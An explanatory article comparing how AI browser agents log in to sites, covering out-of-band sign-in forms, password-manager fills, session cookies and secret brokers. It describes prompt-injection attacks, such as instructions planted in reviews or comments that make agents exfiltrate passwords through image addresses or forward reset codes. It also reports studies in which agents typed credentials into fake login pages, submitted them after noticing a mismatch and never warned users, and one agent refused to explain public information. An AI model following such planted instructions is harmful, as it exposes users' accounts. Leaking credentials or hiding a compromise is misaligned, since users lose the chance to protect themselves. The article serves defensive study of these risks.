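# How computer-use agents log in: prompts outside the agent's view and password managers compared

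## Logins, sessions and what an agent can see

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen or web page and acts on it by clicking, typing and navigating. A browser agent works only inside a browser. People use these agents for tasks on websites, many of which require a password. Two arrangements keep the password from the AI model. The user can type it into a channel that the agent cannot read, or a password manager (a program that keeps a user's logins in an encrypted vault) can fill it in after the user approves.

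Suppose a user has an account with an online contact lens shop, which has her prescription, address and payment card on file. She asks an agent to reorder her usual lenses. The agent opens the shop's site, clicks through to her past orders and reaches a login form with boxes for an email address and a password. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes the user's choice here as giving the agent the password or stopping to do the task herself. The company sells a third option, so it has an interest in making the first two look bad. Whether giving the agent the password is a bad idea depends on what the agent reads and where that material goes.

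### The agent's loop

The model at the centre of an agent has no direct connection to the browser. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models as it stood in November 2026, sets out the cycle:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, among them `screenshot`, `left_click` and `type`.
2. The model replies with one or more of those actions.
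3. The program carries them out on a real or virtual machine and returns the results, an image for a screenshot and a short "OK" for most other actions.
4. The model reads the results and either asks for more actions or answers in text, which ends the task.

OpenAI described the same exchange in its developer guide of late November 2026 and recommended a variant for its GPT-6 Astra model. In this variant, the model writes a short script to operate the browser, and the developer's program runs it.

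In the first rounds of the lens order, the agent might take a screenshot of the shop's front page, click "My account" and take a second screenshot, which shows the login form. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion tool for web pages, the model can also get the page's accessibility tree, the text description of links, buttons and boxes that browsers build for screen readers. The login form would appear there as a few lines such as `textbox "Email" [ref_1]` and `textbox "Password" [ref_2]`. Developers can also switch on actions that are off by default, including one that runs JavaScript inside the page and one that lists the page's network requests.

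The model context is everything the model can read while it works, including page text, screenshots and its own earlier steps. In Anthropic's sample code, the program adds each reply and each result to a list and sends the whole list back with the next request. A password that enters the list at the login page is therefore still there when the agent reaches the checkout, unless the developer has written code to remove it.

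### How a password reaches the context

If the agent types the password itself, the model must already have it, because the `type` action contains the literal text. The action then adds another copy to the running list. A script that logs in would also contain the literal password.

Passwords and codes can also reach the agent through the screen. Browsers mask password fields with dots, so a screenshot of a filled form usually reveals little more than the password's length. But a "show password" button removes the dots, most sites display one-time codes unmasked, and a page that issues a new recovery code or access key has to show it at least once. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a guide to its browser extension as of late November 2026, warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working appears in the screenshots and becomes part of the conversation.

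A password box shows dots but holds the real characters, and a script running in the page can read them. An agent with permission to run JavaScript could therefore pick up a password the user had just typed, even if no screenshot showed it. Network records carry a similar risk. Anthropic tells developers that these records often contain secrets, such as access tokens in web addresses, and advises removing them before the model gets the text.

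Once a password is in the agent's context, it can be copied to places the user may not think of. In November 2026 the Chrome extension saved its side-panel sessions to the user's history, which could be reopened on the user's other devices. Anthropic also ran an automatic check on Claude's actions that had access to the latest screenshot and could keep it in the record of the check. Developers who build their own agents send page text and screenshots to the model's provider, which keeps them under its retention rules. OpenAI noted that its option for not storing a response does not remove every form of retention, and that a company hosting the browser has its own data policy. This copying is not theft, but it means the password may remain in several records after the task ends. The practical remedy is to change the password, because trying to track down every copy is hopeless.

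Auth0, a vendor of login software, goes further and counts any secret in the context as exposed. It argues that a model processes all text as tokens (the short pieces into which it splits its input) and cannot mark some of them as sensitive, so a planted instruction can get the model to repeat a secret word for word. This is too strong as a description of how models behave, because developers train them to refuse such requests and the training often works. It holds up better as a rule for designing a login, because training doesn't guarantee a refusal, while keeping a password out of the context ensures that the model cannot repeat it.

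### Prompt injection

The attack that matters most for agents on the web is prompt injection, in which text placed in content the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a to-do list that looks harmless but contains invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the document. On the lens shop's site, an attacker could put the text in a customer review.

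Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey 128 papers in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* and class this as an attack by an outsider, who cannot talk to the agent but can alter what it retrieves. They consider web agents particularly susceptible because these agents process arbitrary content from unvetted sources. They also list a variant in which the attacker plants false data, such as a wrong value for a payment, but no instructions. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss this.

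An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can easily leak a secret. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) covers one way this can happen. When a browser opens a web address, it sends that address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses they receive. If an attacker gets the agent to load an image from his site, using an address that ends in the user's password, he can read the password in his log.

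Defences have improved. Anthropic reported in its November 2026 guide that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in an internal test built from known effective techniques. The company cautions that novel attacks may fall outside its evaluations.

### What the shop checks, and the cookie it hands out

A password works for anyone who has it, from anywhere, until the user changes it. Because people reuse passwords, one leaked from a shop may also open an email account.

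Many sites also ask for a one-time code. In the common version, an authenticator app and the site share a secret key. Each counts the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970, computes a hash of that count with the key, and shortens the result to six digits. The two codes match, and they expire within a minute or so. The code stops a thief who has only an old password, but it doesn't stop a phishing page, which is a fake login page that passes the password and the code to the real site as the user types them.

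A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, so logging in involves no secret text that a screenshot could capture. The site holds the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in their password manager. At login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site verifies the signature with the public key. The browser ties each passkey to the address of the site that created it, so a look-alike site at another address can't get a signature it can use. Physical security keys work on the same principle, and OpenAI counts them among the strongest defences against phishing.

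All of these checks happen at login. Each request a browser sends is separate from the one before, and the shop cannot ask for a password on every page, so after a successful login it gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data containing a long random identifier. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request. The shop looks up the identifier, finds the account it belongs to and serves the page. This signed-in state is called the session, and it lasts until the cookie expires or the user signs out.

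A thief who copies the cookie into his own browser presents the same identifier, and in the simple case the shop treats him as the customer. He doesn't need the password, one-time code or passkey, because the shop has already checked them and does not check again. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* made this point in August 2026, when ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on the provider's computer and keeps its own cookies, became able to log in. Sites can limit the damage by tying a cookie to one device, asking for the password again before a change of address or payment card, or ending sessions sooner. OpenAI ends sessions sooner for users who choose its stricter account protection.

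An agent does not ordinarily see the session cookie. The cookie does not appear in screenshots, and many sites mark it so that scripts in the page cannot read it. Because some sites do not, Anthropic tells developers to let Claude run JavaScript only in sessions that hold no credentials. Most misuse does not require reading the cookie, however. The browser sends it with every click, so an agent in a signed-in browser can already use the account freely.

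OpenAI points out to developers that the conversation and the browser store data separately, so deleting a chat doesn't delete the browser's cookies, and signing out of a site doesn't remove any password that ended up in the chat. Some products deliberately keep users signed in. Anthropic said in late 2026 that when a user signs in to a site in the built-in browser of Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, Claude can still access that site in later sessions on the same computer.

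### The secret, the destination and the session

A login by an agent can therefore go wrong in three places, and a safeguard for one may do nothing for the others.

The secret is the password, one-time code or key. Credential exposure means the secret has leaked to the model, a log or an attacker.

The destination is the site that receives the secret. Hiding a secret from the agent does not protect it if the agent has chosen the wrong destination. Suppose the agent searches for the lens shop and follows an advertisement to a copy of it at a slightly different address. The user then types her password into a form that the agent cannot see. The password never appears in the conversation or reaches the model, but whoever runs the copy now has it.

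The use of the session covers everything that happens in the account after login. An agent that logs in to the right site without seeing the password can still order a product in the wrong strength, or follow instructions planted in a review and send the parcel to a stranger. These are unauthorised actions, meaning actions in an account that the user did not ask for or approve. An unauthorised action in one account can also defeat the protection of a password for another. In an example from OpenAI, an agent with access to the user's email is looking for a restaurant when it reads a malicious comment, which tells it to fetch a password reset code from the inbox and send it to the attacker's site. The attacker could then use the code to set a new password without learning the old one.

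1Password's security notes for its Claude integration divide responsibility in much the same way. 1Password takes responsibility for how a credential is stored, approved, delivered and filled. It lists two accepted risks among others: the destination site controls a password once it is submitted, and the agent product's own safeguards govern what the agent does after signing in.

### Two ways to keep the password from the model

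An out-of-band prompt is a request to the user to enter a credential through a channel the agent cannot read. The channel may be a separate form, as in ChatGPT's cloud browser by November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the login the user typed into that form went directly to the remote browser without passing through the model. The channel may also be the agent's own browser in takeover mode, in which the user controls the browser and the agent stops capturing the screen. OpenAI built this mode into ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025.

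In a password-manager fill, the password manager enters the stored credential into the page after the user approves. With 1Password for Claude, for example, the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, and Claude stops reading the site until the login is complete.

Out-of-band prompts and password-manager fills overlap. The window where the user approves a fill is also out of band, since the agent can neither read it nor click in it. ChatGPT's sign-in form works with password managers, as Notebookcheck reported in August 2026, so the user doesn't have to type from memory. The main difference is that the user supplies the secret herself in an out-of-band prompt, whereas with a password-manager fill she only gives consent and the software enters a secret it already holds.

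A user who types her password has to judge for herself whether the page belongs to the lens shop, with whatever help the product gives her. A password manager instead applies an address check, which means it fills a saved login only on a site whose address matches the saved one. It won't fill the login on a look-alike shop, even if the user, in a hurry, would have approved the page. But she has to trust the password manager and its link to the agent, and she must have saved the login on the genuine site.

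A login that uses a password manager is not necessarily a fill in this sense. TechStackups, a site for developers, describes a connector that lets an agent retrieve logins from a vault in Bitwarden, another password manager. The vault stores passwords encrypted, but the connector returns the requested one in plain text, so it enters the model's context just as it would if the user pasted it into the chat. The connector also lets the agent reach the other logins in the vault, which pasting one password would not.

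## Agents that are given the password

The simplest way to let an agent log in is to give it the password. The lens customer can write it in her request. A developer can put it in the background text that goes to the model with each task, or connect the agent to a store of logins it can read, as the Bitwarden connector does. In each case, the password is in the model's context or the model can retrieve it with one action, and the model decides which page receives it. Several research groups tested how models make that decision in 2026 and found that they mostly made it badly.

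### A login the task did not need

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) studies agents that meet an unnecessary login prompt during an ordinary task. It assumes an attacker who runs a copy of a real web page with a false login prompt on it, as well as the login page behind the prompt. The attacker does not know what the user asked for, which model the agent uses or what safety instructions the model has.

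The researchers cloned 80 web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites. They paired the pages with 1,175 tasks from Mind2Web, an existing collection of realistic web tasks such as finding a detail on a page or comparing items. Each task's background text contained invented credentials. The agent started in a fresh browser and could take at most five steps.

Guo and colleagues used two main measures, both based on logs of the agent's actions, not the agent's own account of what it did. The login entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent clicked the false login prompt. The attack success rate is the share in which it then typed the sensitive details into the attacker's form.

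To compare models, Guo and colleagues ran the same agent software, Browser-Use (an open-source program that lets a model control a browser), with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents entered the false login path in 93% of runs and leaked the details in 86%. The gap between the two figures came mainly from incomplete runs by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, not from caution. These two models sometimes left the form half filled, stopped early or drifted back to the original task. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually finished the form once they had opened it. Guo and colleagues infer that a model that is better at completing tasks may also be better at completing the attacker's. This is plausible, but four models are few to base it on.

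They then kept GPT-4o and changed the agent software. Across Browser-Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern, the login entry rate ranged from 84% to 94% and leakage from 68% to 89%. Skyvern has a separate component that validates each step, but it checks whether the task is progressing, and filling in the form counted as progress once the false login had become part of the plan.

An attacker can also try again. The researchers gave each page nine attempts by running three tasks three times each. With Browser-Use, each of the four models gave the details to every one of the 80 pages at least once.

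Guo and colleagues report that defences in the task instruction, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the supervision of actions reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. They give no figures, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The four models are no longer the newest, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The study also doesn't include genuine login pages for comparison, so an agent that ignored every login prompt would have scored perfectly, even though it would be useless for a task that requires logging in, such as ordering lenses.

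### Newer models and genuine logins

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October 2026 and gave them genuine logins as well as false ones. The seven models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health providers, and gave the agents account data for them. In the two main settings, each phishing case had a matching legitimate case with the same service and request but the correct address.

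In one setting, the user supplied a web address and asked the agent to log in to a named service. In the other, the agent had all the account data and the user asked it only to sort an inbox. Every model leaked information in both settings, so an agent can give away a password even when nobody has asked it to log in.

The models leaked less while sorting the inbox, but they also left more of the legitimate tasks undone. Ahmed and colleagues measure this with a false-refusal rate, the share of legitimate runs in which the agent submitted no form. Requests worded to make the agent cautious could leave almost all the legitimate tasks incomplete. A low leak rate alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because the agent may just be doing less.

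Telling the agent to verify the address and giving it the trusted addresses did improve both measures. Most models leaked less and completed more genuine logins in the setting where the user asked the agent to log in. This is the best evidence in favour of instructing the model, and it shows how much the content of the instruction matters. With only general safety advice, the model has to work out what a safe site looks like. The list gives it the information a password manager uses to check addresses, although the model still has to make the comparison and act on the result.

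The hardest test used phishing emails about real business, such as an account problem that needed attention. To succeed, the agent had to ignore the false link, find the genuine address in its account data or an earlier email, and log in there without leaking anything. The success rate ranged from 0% to 27.7%, depending on the model.

The tests all ran in a simulator with fictional services, where the agent had a few actions and read pages as text, so the rates probably don't carry over to any particular product. Still, some newer models also fell for false login pages.

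### A separate agent to guard the passwords

A developer might try to improve on this by giving the logins to a second agent with strict rules, instead of to the agent that reads web pages. Malla and Siby (2026) built such a system in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. A dispatcher passed each task to one of five specialists, for example in shopping or social media. Only a credential manager, also an AI agent, had access to the stored logins. When a specialist reached a login form, it called on the credential manager, which typed the password into the page and had orders not to pass it to any other agent.

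The test user had a saved Amazon login and asked the system to deal with an email and follow a link in it. The link opened a fake Amazon login page at an unrelated address. Malla and Siby counted a full compromise only when both the username and the password reached the attacker's server. They ran the test with four models, and for comparison they also gave the whole job to a single agent with all the tools.

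Of 288 runs, 241 ended in full compromise, two leaked half of the login and 45 leaked nothing. Each percentage below comes from 36 runs.

| Model | Full compromise, single agent | Full compromise, team with a credential manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |

Dividing the work among several agents made almost no difference for three of the models, but GPT-5.4, the only one that usually resisted, did much worse. Malla and Siby attribute this to information being lost as it passes between agents. The shopping specialist trusts a page that another agent has opened, and the credential manager receives the request for the Amazon login from an agent it also trusts. No single agent sees both that the link came from an email and that the address isn't Amazon's, which together would expose the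 page.

In a third of the runs, the researchers gave the agents written security rules labelled non-negotiable. The rules required the credential manager never to disclose a password in any form, to put it only in the intended password field, to treat text on a page as untrusted and to check the full context before filling anything in. With these rules, the rate of full compromise fell from 100% to 75% for the GPT-5.2 team and from 92% to 58% for the GPT-5.4 team. The Claude models leaked about as often with the rules as without them. Each percentage comes from only 12 runs, so the two drops amount to three and four runs, and either could be due to chance.

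The rules also did not require the credential manager to compare the page's address with the one saved with the login. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on general security advice, but weaker evidence against relying on a precise rule like the one that helped in *CredLeakBench*.

In five runs, the agents noted that the page's title and address did not match. They looked for a login saved under the actual address and found none, which should have ended the attempt. In three of those runs, the system then fetched the Amazon login and submitted it anyway. A password manager that refuses to fill a form at the wrong address does not then look for another login to try.

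The Claude agents never warned of a phishing attempt in this test, and the GPT agents did so in at most 6% of runs. Users would therefore seldom have known that their password had leaked and that they needed to change it quickly.

Written rules worked better in another of Malla and Siby's tests, in which agents that hit a checkout error could send the user's live session data to an attacker. With the rules in place, this never happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in either arrangement, or with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as single agents. Uploading session data to an unfamiliar site is probably easier for a model to detect as unsafe than typing a password into a login form. But zero leaks in 12 runs is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of about 22%.

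### Demonstrations by two security firms

Okta and LayerX, which both sell security products, have published examples of agents leaking credentials. Neither firm reports how often its attacks succeed over repeated runs, so the examples show that such leaks are possible but not how common they are.

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes Okta's tests of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on a user's own computer. The testers asked one agent to complete an enquiry form on the website of an imaginary pie business. The agent entered all its stored credentials, including passwords and API keys (secret strings that let a program use an online service), in the email box. No attacker was involved. The agent ran on a small model without the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream models.

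Another of their agents handed over a token for a test Gmail account when asked. It warned only afterwards that showing the token in a chat was a security risk, and advised the user to revoke it. Kirk and Daly add that Claude models often detected suspicious requests and stayed wary for the rest of the conversation. Agents could also be too wary. One refused to explain how a session token was stored until the testers pointed out that the information was public.

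LayerX tested six AI browsers and extensions, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Chrome extension. A malicious page got all six to copy credentials from a GitHub repository (a project folder on a site where developers keep code) and give them to the attacker. The credentials were in a plain text file made for the test. Nobody had given them to the agents, but the agents could open the file because the user was already signed in to the account that held it. An agent could reach a password in an old email or a shared document the same way.

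LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so the versions it tested are now old. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) relayed LayerX's account that OpenAI had fixed the problem, Perplexity had closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's patch had failed.

### Telling a model to keep a secret

Like training, an instruction makes a leak less likely without ruling it out. Even a rate as low as the one in Anthropic's internal test, below 0.08%, matters because attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had a 0.08% chance of success and all were independent, the probability of at least one success in a thousand would be 1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can change the text until something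 works.

Passwords are harder for a model to protect than secrets it never has to reveal. A model can follow the rule "never reveal this" quite strictly if the secret is, say, an unannounced product name, but every login sends the password to a site. The rule therefore has to be "reveal this only to the right site", and an attacker can defeat it by deceiving the model that applies it about which site is the right one. Malla and Siby's credential manager could try to follow its instruction to use only the intended password field and still fail, because it mistook the box on the false page for that field.

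If the agent is not given the password, the model no longer has to make that judgement. Kirk and Daly write, "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." But LayerX's test shows that an agent may be able to fetch a secret nobody gave it, so the password has to be absent from the files and accounts the agent can open as well as from the prompt.

Models are improving, and a precise rule with a list of addresses takes almost no effort to add. Developers should add such rules as a reasonable second layer. If the rules are the only layer, the user has to rely on the model to be right every time. They also push the model towards refusing genuine logins, because an agent that holds the password has to be more suspicious than one that doesn't.

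### Keeping the secret outside the agent

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, set out the case for removal in September 2026. They work for Corvic AI and tested their employer's own product. Their subject is API keys, but most of the argument applies to passwords. They describe exposure as a chain of five stages:

1. Introduction: a user or developer puts a reusable secret into a message, a prompt, a file or a tool's settings.
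2. Propagation: the system copies it into the model context, the conversation history, logs, memory and error messages.
3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious tool or an ordinary mistake by the model leads to a request to disclose or misuse it.
4. Execution: the secret authorises an action, such as reading, changing or deleting data.
5. Persistence: whoever has copied the secret can go on using it elsewhere, long after the task has ended.

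If the secret never enters anything the agent can read, the introduction and propagation stages do not occur, and most of the copies are never made. The execution stage remains, because an agent without the key may still be able to request a harmful action that the key permits. Kenney and colleagues therefore also want permissions to be limited, humans to approve serious actions, and keys to be replaced regularly. They want software outside the model to decide which actions are allowed because, they write, a model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point".

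In this design, a vault holds the keys. The agent's code names a connection, for example to GitHub, and makes a request without a key. A trusted component adds the key on the way out, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connection, so the agent can't have the key sent anywhere else.

All 16 checks in the test on 27 September 2026 gave the result specified in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it held no key. The key did not appear in replies from three websites that send back whatever they receive, and an unrelated service replied that the request lacked authentication. The researchers also searched the program's environment settings and 12 common file locations and found no credentials. One connection, to a source of economic data, failed because the vault put the key in the request's header and the service required it in the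 web address. Nothing leaked, but the user would not have got the data.

The sixteen checks were run by the product's maker and amount to little more than a functional test. The researchers did not test the vault with an agent under attack, and they did not test redirects or browser tools. They also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, prompt injection from 25 to 12, and a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' opinions, but their order is sensible because hiding a key does not limit what the key allows.

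*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a research prototype from April 2026 that is also meant to narrow that. The prototype is a broker, a separate program on the user's machine that holds the secrets and carries out requests for the agent. The agent first asks for permission for one kind of action, such as sending a particular type of request to a particular address. If the policy allows it, the broker issues a permission that works only in the current session, for a limited time and a limited number of uses. The agent then submits its request, and the broker checks its destination and form, adds the key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply.

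Jin and colleagues compared the broker with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When prompts asked for an API key, both of those systems disclosed it in every trial, and the broker never did. The trials used fixed, scripted prompts, so the 100% rate is not an estimate of how often a working agent would disclose a key. None of the three systems leaked SSH keys, which control access to remote computers, or carried out an unauthorised action. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a broker keeps API keys hidden, but it provides no evidence that the narrow permissions prevent misuse, because no misuse occurred with any of the systems. The broker added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, and all the legitimate tasks succeeded. It does not protect secrets from an attacker who gains full control of the computer, since the attacker could then read the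 broker's memory.

API keys suit this arrangement because a separate program can attach the key and send the request without involving the agent. The lens shop's login form is more awkward because the password has to go into a page the agent is operating.

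## ChatGPT: the user types the password outside the agent's view

An agent operating the lens shop's login page can give up control of the page while the user types the password. OpenAI has relied on this since 2025. At first, it let the user take over the agent's own browser. It later released a browser that could not log in anywhere, and in August 2026 it added a separate sign-in form.

### Takeover mode

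OpenAI introduced takeover mode in January 2025 with the research preview of Operator, a browser agent, and kept the mode when it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent that July. Both agents worked in a virtual browser on OpenAI's computers, and the user could watch the browser from her own screen.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the later product, describes how a login worked. The agent paused at the login page and asked the user to take control. She chose "Take over browser" from a menu and typed her password into the shop's own page. ChatGPT captured no screenshots while she was in control. When she gave the browser back, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. OpenAI warned that this sometimes failed and that the agent might then have to restart or ask her again.

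OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), explains the design by saying that the model doesn't need the password "and it's safer if it never sees it". OpenAI also promised not to collect or store anything the user typed during a takeover. Stopping the screenshots keeps the password from the model, but the keystrokes still travel to a browser on OpenAI's computers, and the user has only the company's promise that nothing there records them.

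The protection also ended as soon as she gave the browser back. Screenshots from before and after the takeover stayed in the conversation history until she deleted the chat, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of staff and contractors could view them, for example to investigate abuse or, unless she had opted out, to improve the models. If the shop showed a new recovery code straight after login and she returned control before closing that page, the next screenshot would capture the code.

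At launch, a connector to a service such as Gmail let the agent read and summarise messages but not act on the site. To do that, the agent still had to ask the user to take over the browser and log in.

For tasks that need no account, OpenAI also had a "logged out mode" in which ChatGPT acts without the user's credentials (Fortune, October 2025).

### The browser that refused every login

In July 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks, with a cloud browser that was always logged out. OpenAI stated that at launch the browser would not accept credentials, use autofill or a password manager, sign in to a website or complete a payment. It could save cookies, but these did not log it in to any account. At the lens shop, it could have compared prices in public listings, but at the login page it would have stopped and handed the page back to the customer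 to continue herself.

This is a very strong safeguard because the agent receives no password and enters no account. A planted instruction could still mislead the agent on public pages or reach data in apps the user had connected, but the agent would have no signed-in website to act on. However, without signing in, the agent can't reorder the lenses.

Users of the desktop app could already log in another way. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a guide from the same month, describes a browser on the user's own computer in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page. Users signed in on that page and could use autofill, password management and browser extensions. OpenAI told them to enter credentials only in the browser and never in the chat. OpenAI did not state in the guide whether ChatGPT stopped looking at the page while they typed, as the company had promised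 for takeover mode.

### The sign-in form

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI reversed the cloud browser's refusal for some websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) show that the change applied at first to subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI described the login in its help page, as it stood in late November, roughly as follows:

1. The agent reaches a login page that the product supports, and pauses.
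2. A separate review model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
3. ChatGPT shows the user a sign-in form, with the website's address and a preview of the site's own form. She can also inspect the live website.
4. She enters her username and password in ChatGPT's form, and a security code if the site wants one.
5. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, without passing through the model.
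6. Once the site has accepted the login, the agent continues in the signed-in session.

In takeover mode, the user operates the shop's page herself. With the form, she types into ChatGPT, and software enters what she typed on the page. The form is easier to use on a phone, where a desktop website can be fiddly, but she has to rely more on the address and the preview because she may never look at the shop's actual page.

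The model sees everything up to and including the login page before the pause, and the account afterwards. OpenAI promises that the model sees neither the username nor the password, but this can only cover what the user enters in the form. Many shops show the customer's email address in the account settings, so an agent working in the account may well learn the username. It is much less likely to learn the password, because a site has no good reason to display it.

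Takeover remains a fallback. When ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the cloud browser on her phone or computer, and she can also request a takeover link at any time. In the November help page, OpenAI gives its assurance about credentials only for the form and does not repeat its 2025 promise that takeover stops the screenshots. That promise may still hold, but OpenAI directs users to the form for credentials, and a cautious user will use takeover only for steps the form can't handle.

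The form did not always work at first. A day after the form's release, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) reported mixed results on MacStories, a site about Apple products. Voorhees couldn't get the feature to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Security measures on some websites kept him from logging in, and at times ChatGPT asked him to take over a browser that had frozen or that showed no login panel. The feature worked better on an iPhone. On a site with a simple username and password, the form appeared, he logged in and the agent answered his questions from the account. Apple's dashboard for affiliate links required a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), so he took over the browser and solved several before he could log in.

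Voorhees tried only a few sites, on the second day, so his account is better evidence of early faults than of how the form works now. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no change to the form between 21 September and 30 October. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the typed form was still available on 3 December, although dots, ChatGPT's always-on assistants, could by then sign in with saved passwords.

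### Why a user might prefer to type

The best argument for typing the password is that it exposes little else. The user doesn't connect a vault, so no faulty link between the agent and a vault can endanger her other logins. Unlike the Bitwarden connector, the form handles one login at a time, so any damage starts with a single account.

The user can also type a login that she has never saved, such as one she keeps on paper, shares with a relative or has just received from an employer. She can enter unusual second factors too, such as a code read out over the phone, a number from a bank's card reader or the third and seventh letters of a memorable word. If a step doesn't fit the form, she may be able to complete it by takeover, as Voorhees did with the CAPTCHA.

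ChatGPT's form does not work for every login. OpenAI limits it to supported sign-in pages, and websites can block automated browsers even when the same page works in the user's own browser. Passkeys and physical security keys are also a problem because they leave the user nothing to type. OpenAI's help page mentions passwords, two-factor codes and security codes, but no way to use a passkey or security key with the remote browser. If there is none, users cannot use the login methods that resist phishing best.

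Involving the user in each login gives her a chance to notice an unnecessary one. The agents in *LoginTrap* could fill in a needless login form because they already held the credentials. An agent without credentials might follow the same prompt, but it would have to ask the user for them. If she had only asked it to compare lens prices, she could reasonably wonder why that required her password. But she gets this chance only when the site requires a login, and while a session lasts, later tasks can use the account without asking her to sign in.

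### Recognising a false page

She may also struggle to judge the request. If the agent lands on a fake copy of the lens shop's site while she is doing something else, the sign-in request fits the task she gave it, and ChatGPT's form looks the same as always. Unlike someone who browses to a shop herself, she didn't see how the agent got there.

To guard against fake sites, OpenAI has a review model check the request before the user sees it, and shows her where her details will go. The review model has one advantage over Malla and Siby's credential manager because its specific job is to look for deception, whereas the credential manager had to complete the login. But OpenAI does not mention giving the review model a list of genuine addresses. Without one, the model has to infer from the page and the request whether a shop is real, which is hard when the site is a careful copy at a plausible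 address. In *CredLeakBench*, an instruction to check against such a list helped most models.

OpenAI's help page gives no figures for how many fake pages the review model misses or real ones it blocks. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" and tells users to check website addresses and sign-in previews themselves.

A preview of the form can reveal a crude fake, such as a page that claims to be the lens shop but has another company's logo. Neither the preview nor the live website is much help against a good copy, because the attacker can reproduce the logo, the colours and every box. The attacker cannot use the shop's real address, so the user should compare the address with an old order confirmation or a bookmark, or put the correct one in her original request. If she misses a false address, a one-time code won't protect her.

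An agent following a planted instruction might also bypass the form by asking for the password in the conversation. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details there, so users should refuse if ChatGPT asks for a password anywhere except in the form or the browser.

### Which address does a password manager see?

A password manager's address check would solve much of this problem if it still worked with the form. OpenAI announced on 25 August that the cloud browser "supports the use of password managers", but did not explain which address a password manager would compare with the saved one.

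A password manager normally checks the address of the page or app that contains the login boxes. Here the boxes appear to belong to ChatGPT. Go9x's *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?*, an account of the feature in use, describes a sign-in dialogue inside the chat. The cloud browser doesn't use the extensions or saved passwords in the user's own browser. If her password manager treats the dialogue like any other form, it will look for a ChatGPT login and won't suggest the one for the lens shop. She can still search the vault and select the shop's login by hand. That saves typing, but nothing would then stop her from sending the real password to the copy of the shop's site.

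OpenAI may instead pass the shop's address to the password manager, which could then apply its usual rule. El Balad's *حتقلب الموازين.. ChatGPT يطلق خدمة جديدة.. إليك كيفية استخدامها*, an Arabic news report from August 2026, mentions a window for choosing a password manager. This could point to a closer connection than ordinary autofill, but the report is second-hand and doesn't mention addresses. Xcelcor checked OpenAI's help pages in early December and found no steps for using a phone's own password manager.

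It is therefore unknown whether a password manager used with the form checks the real site's address or only ChatGPT's. The login it suggests can give the user a hint. If it suggests the lens shop's login unprompted, it has probably received the shop's address; it probably hasn't if it suggests a ChatGPT login or nothing. Until OpenAI explains how this works, she should read the address herself, even when a password manager fills in the login.

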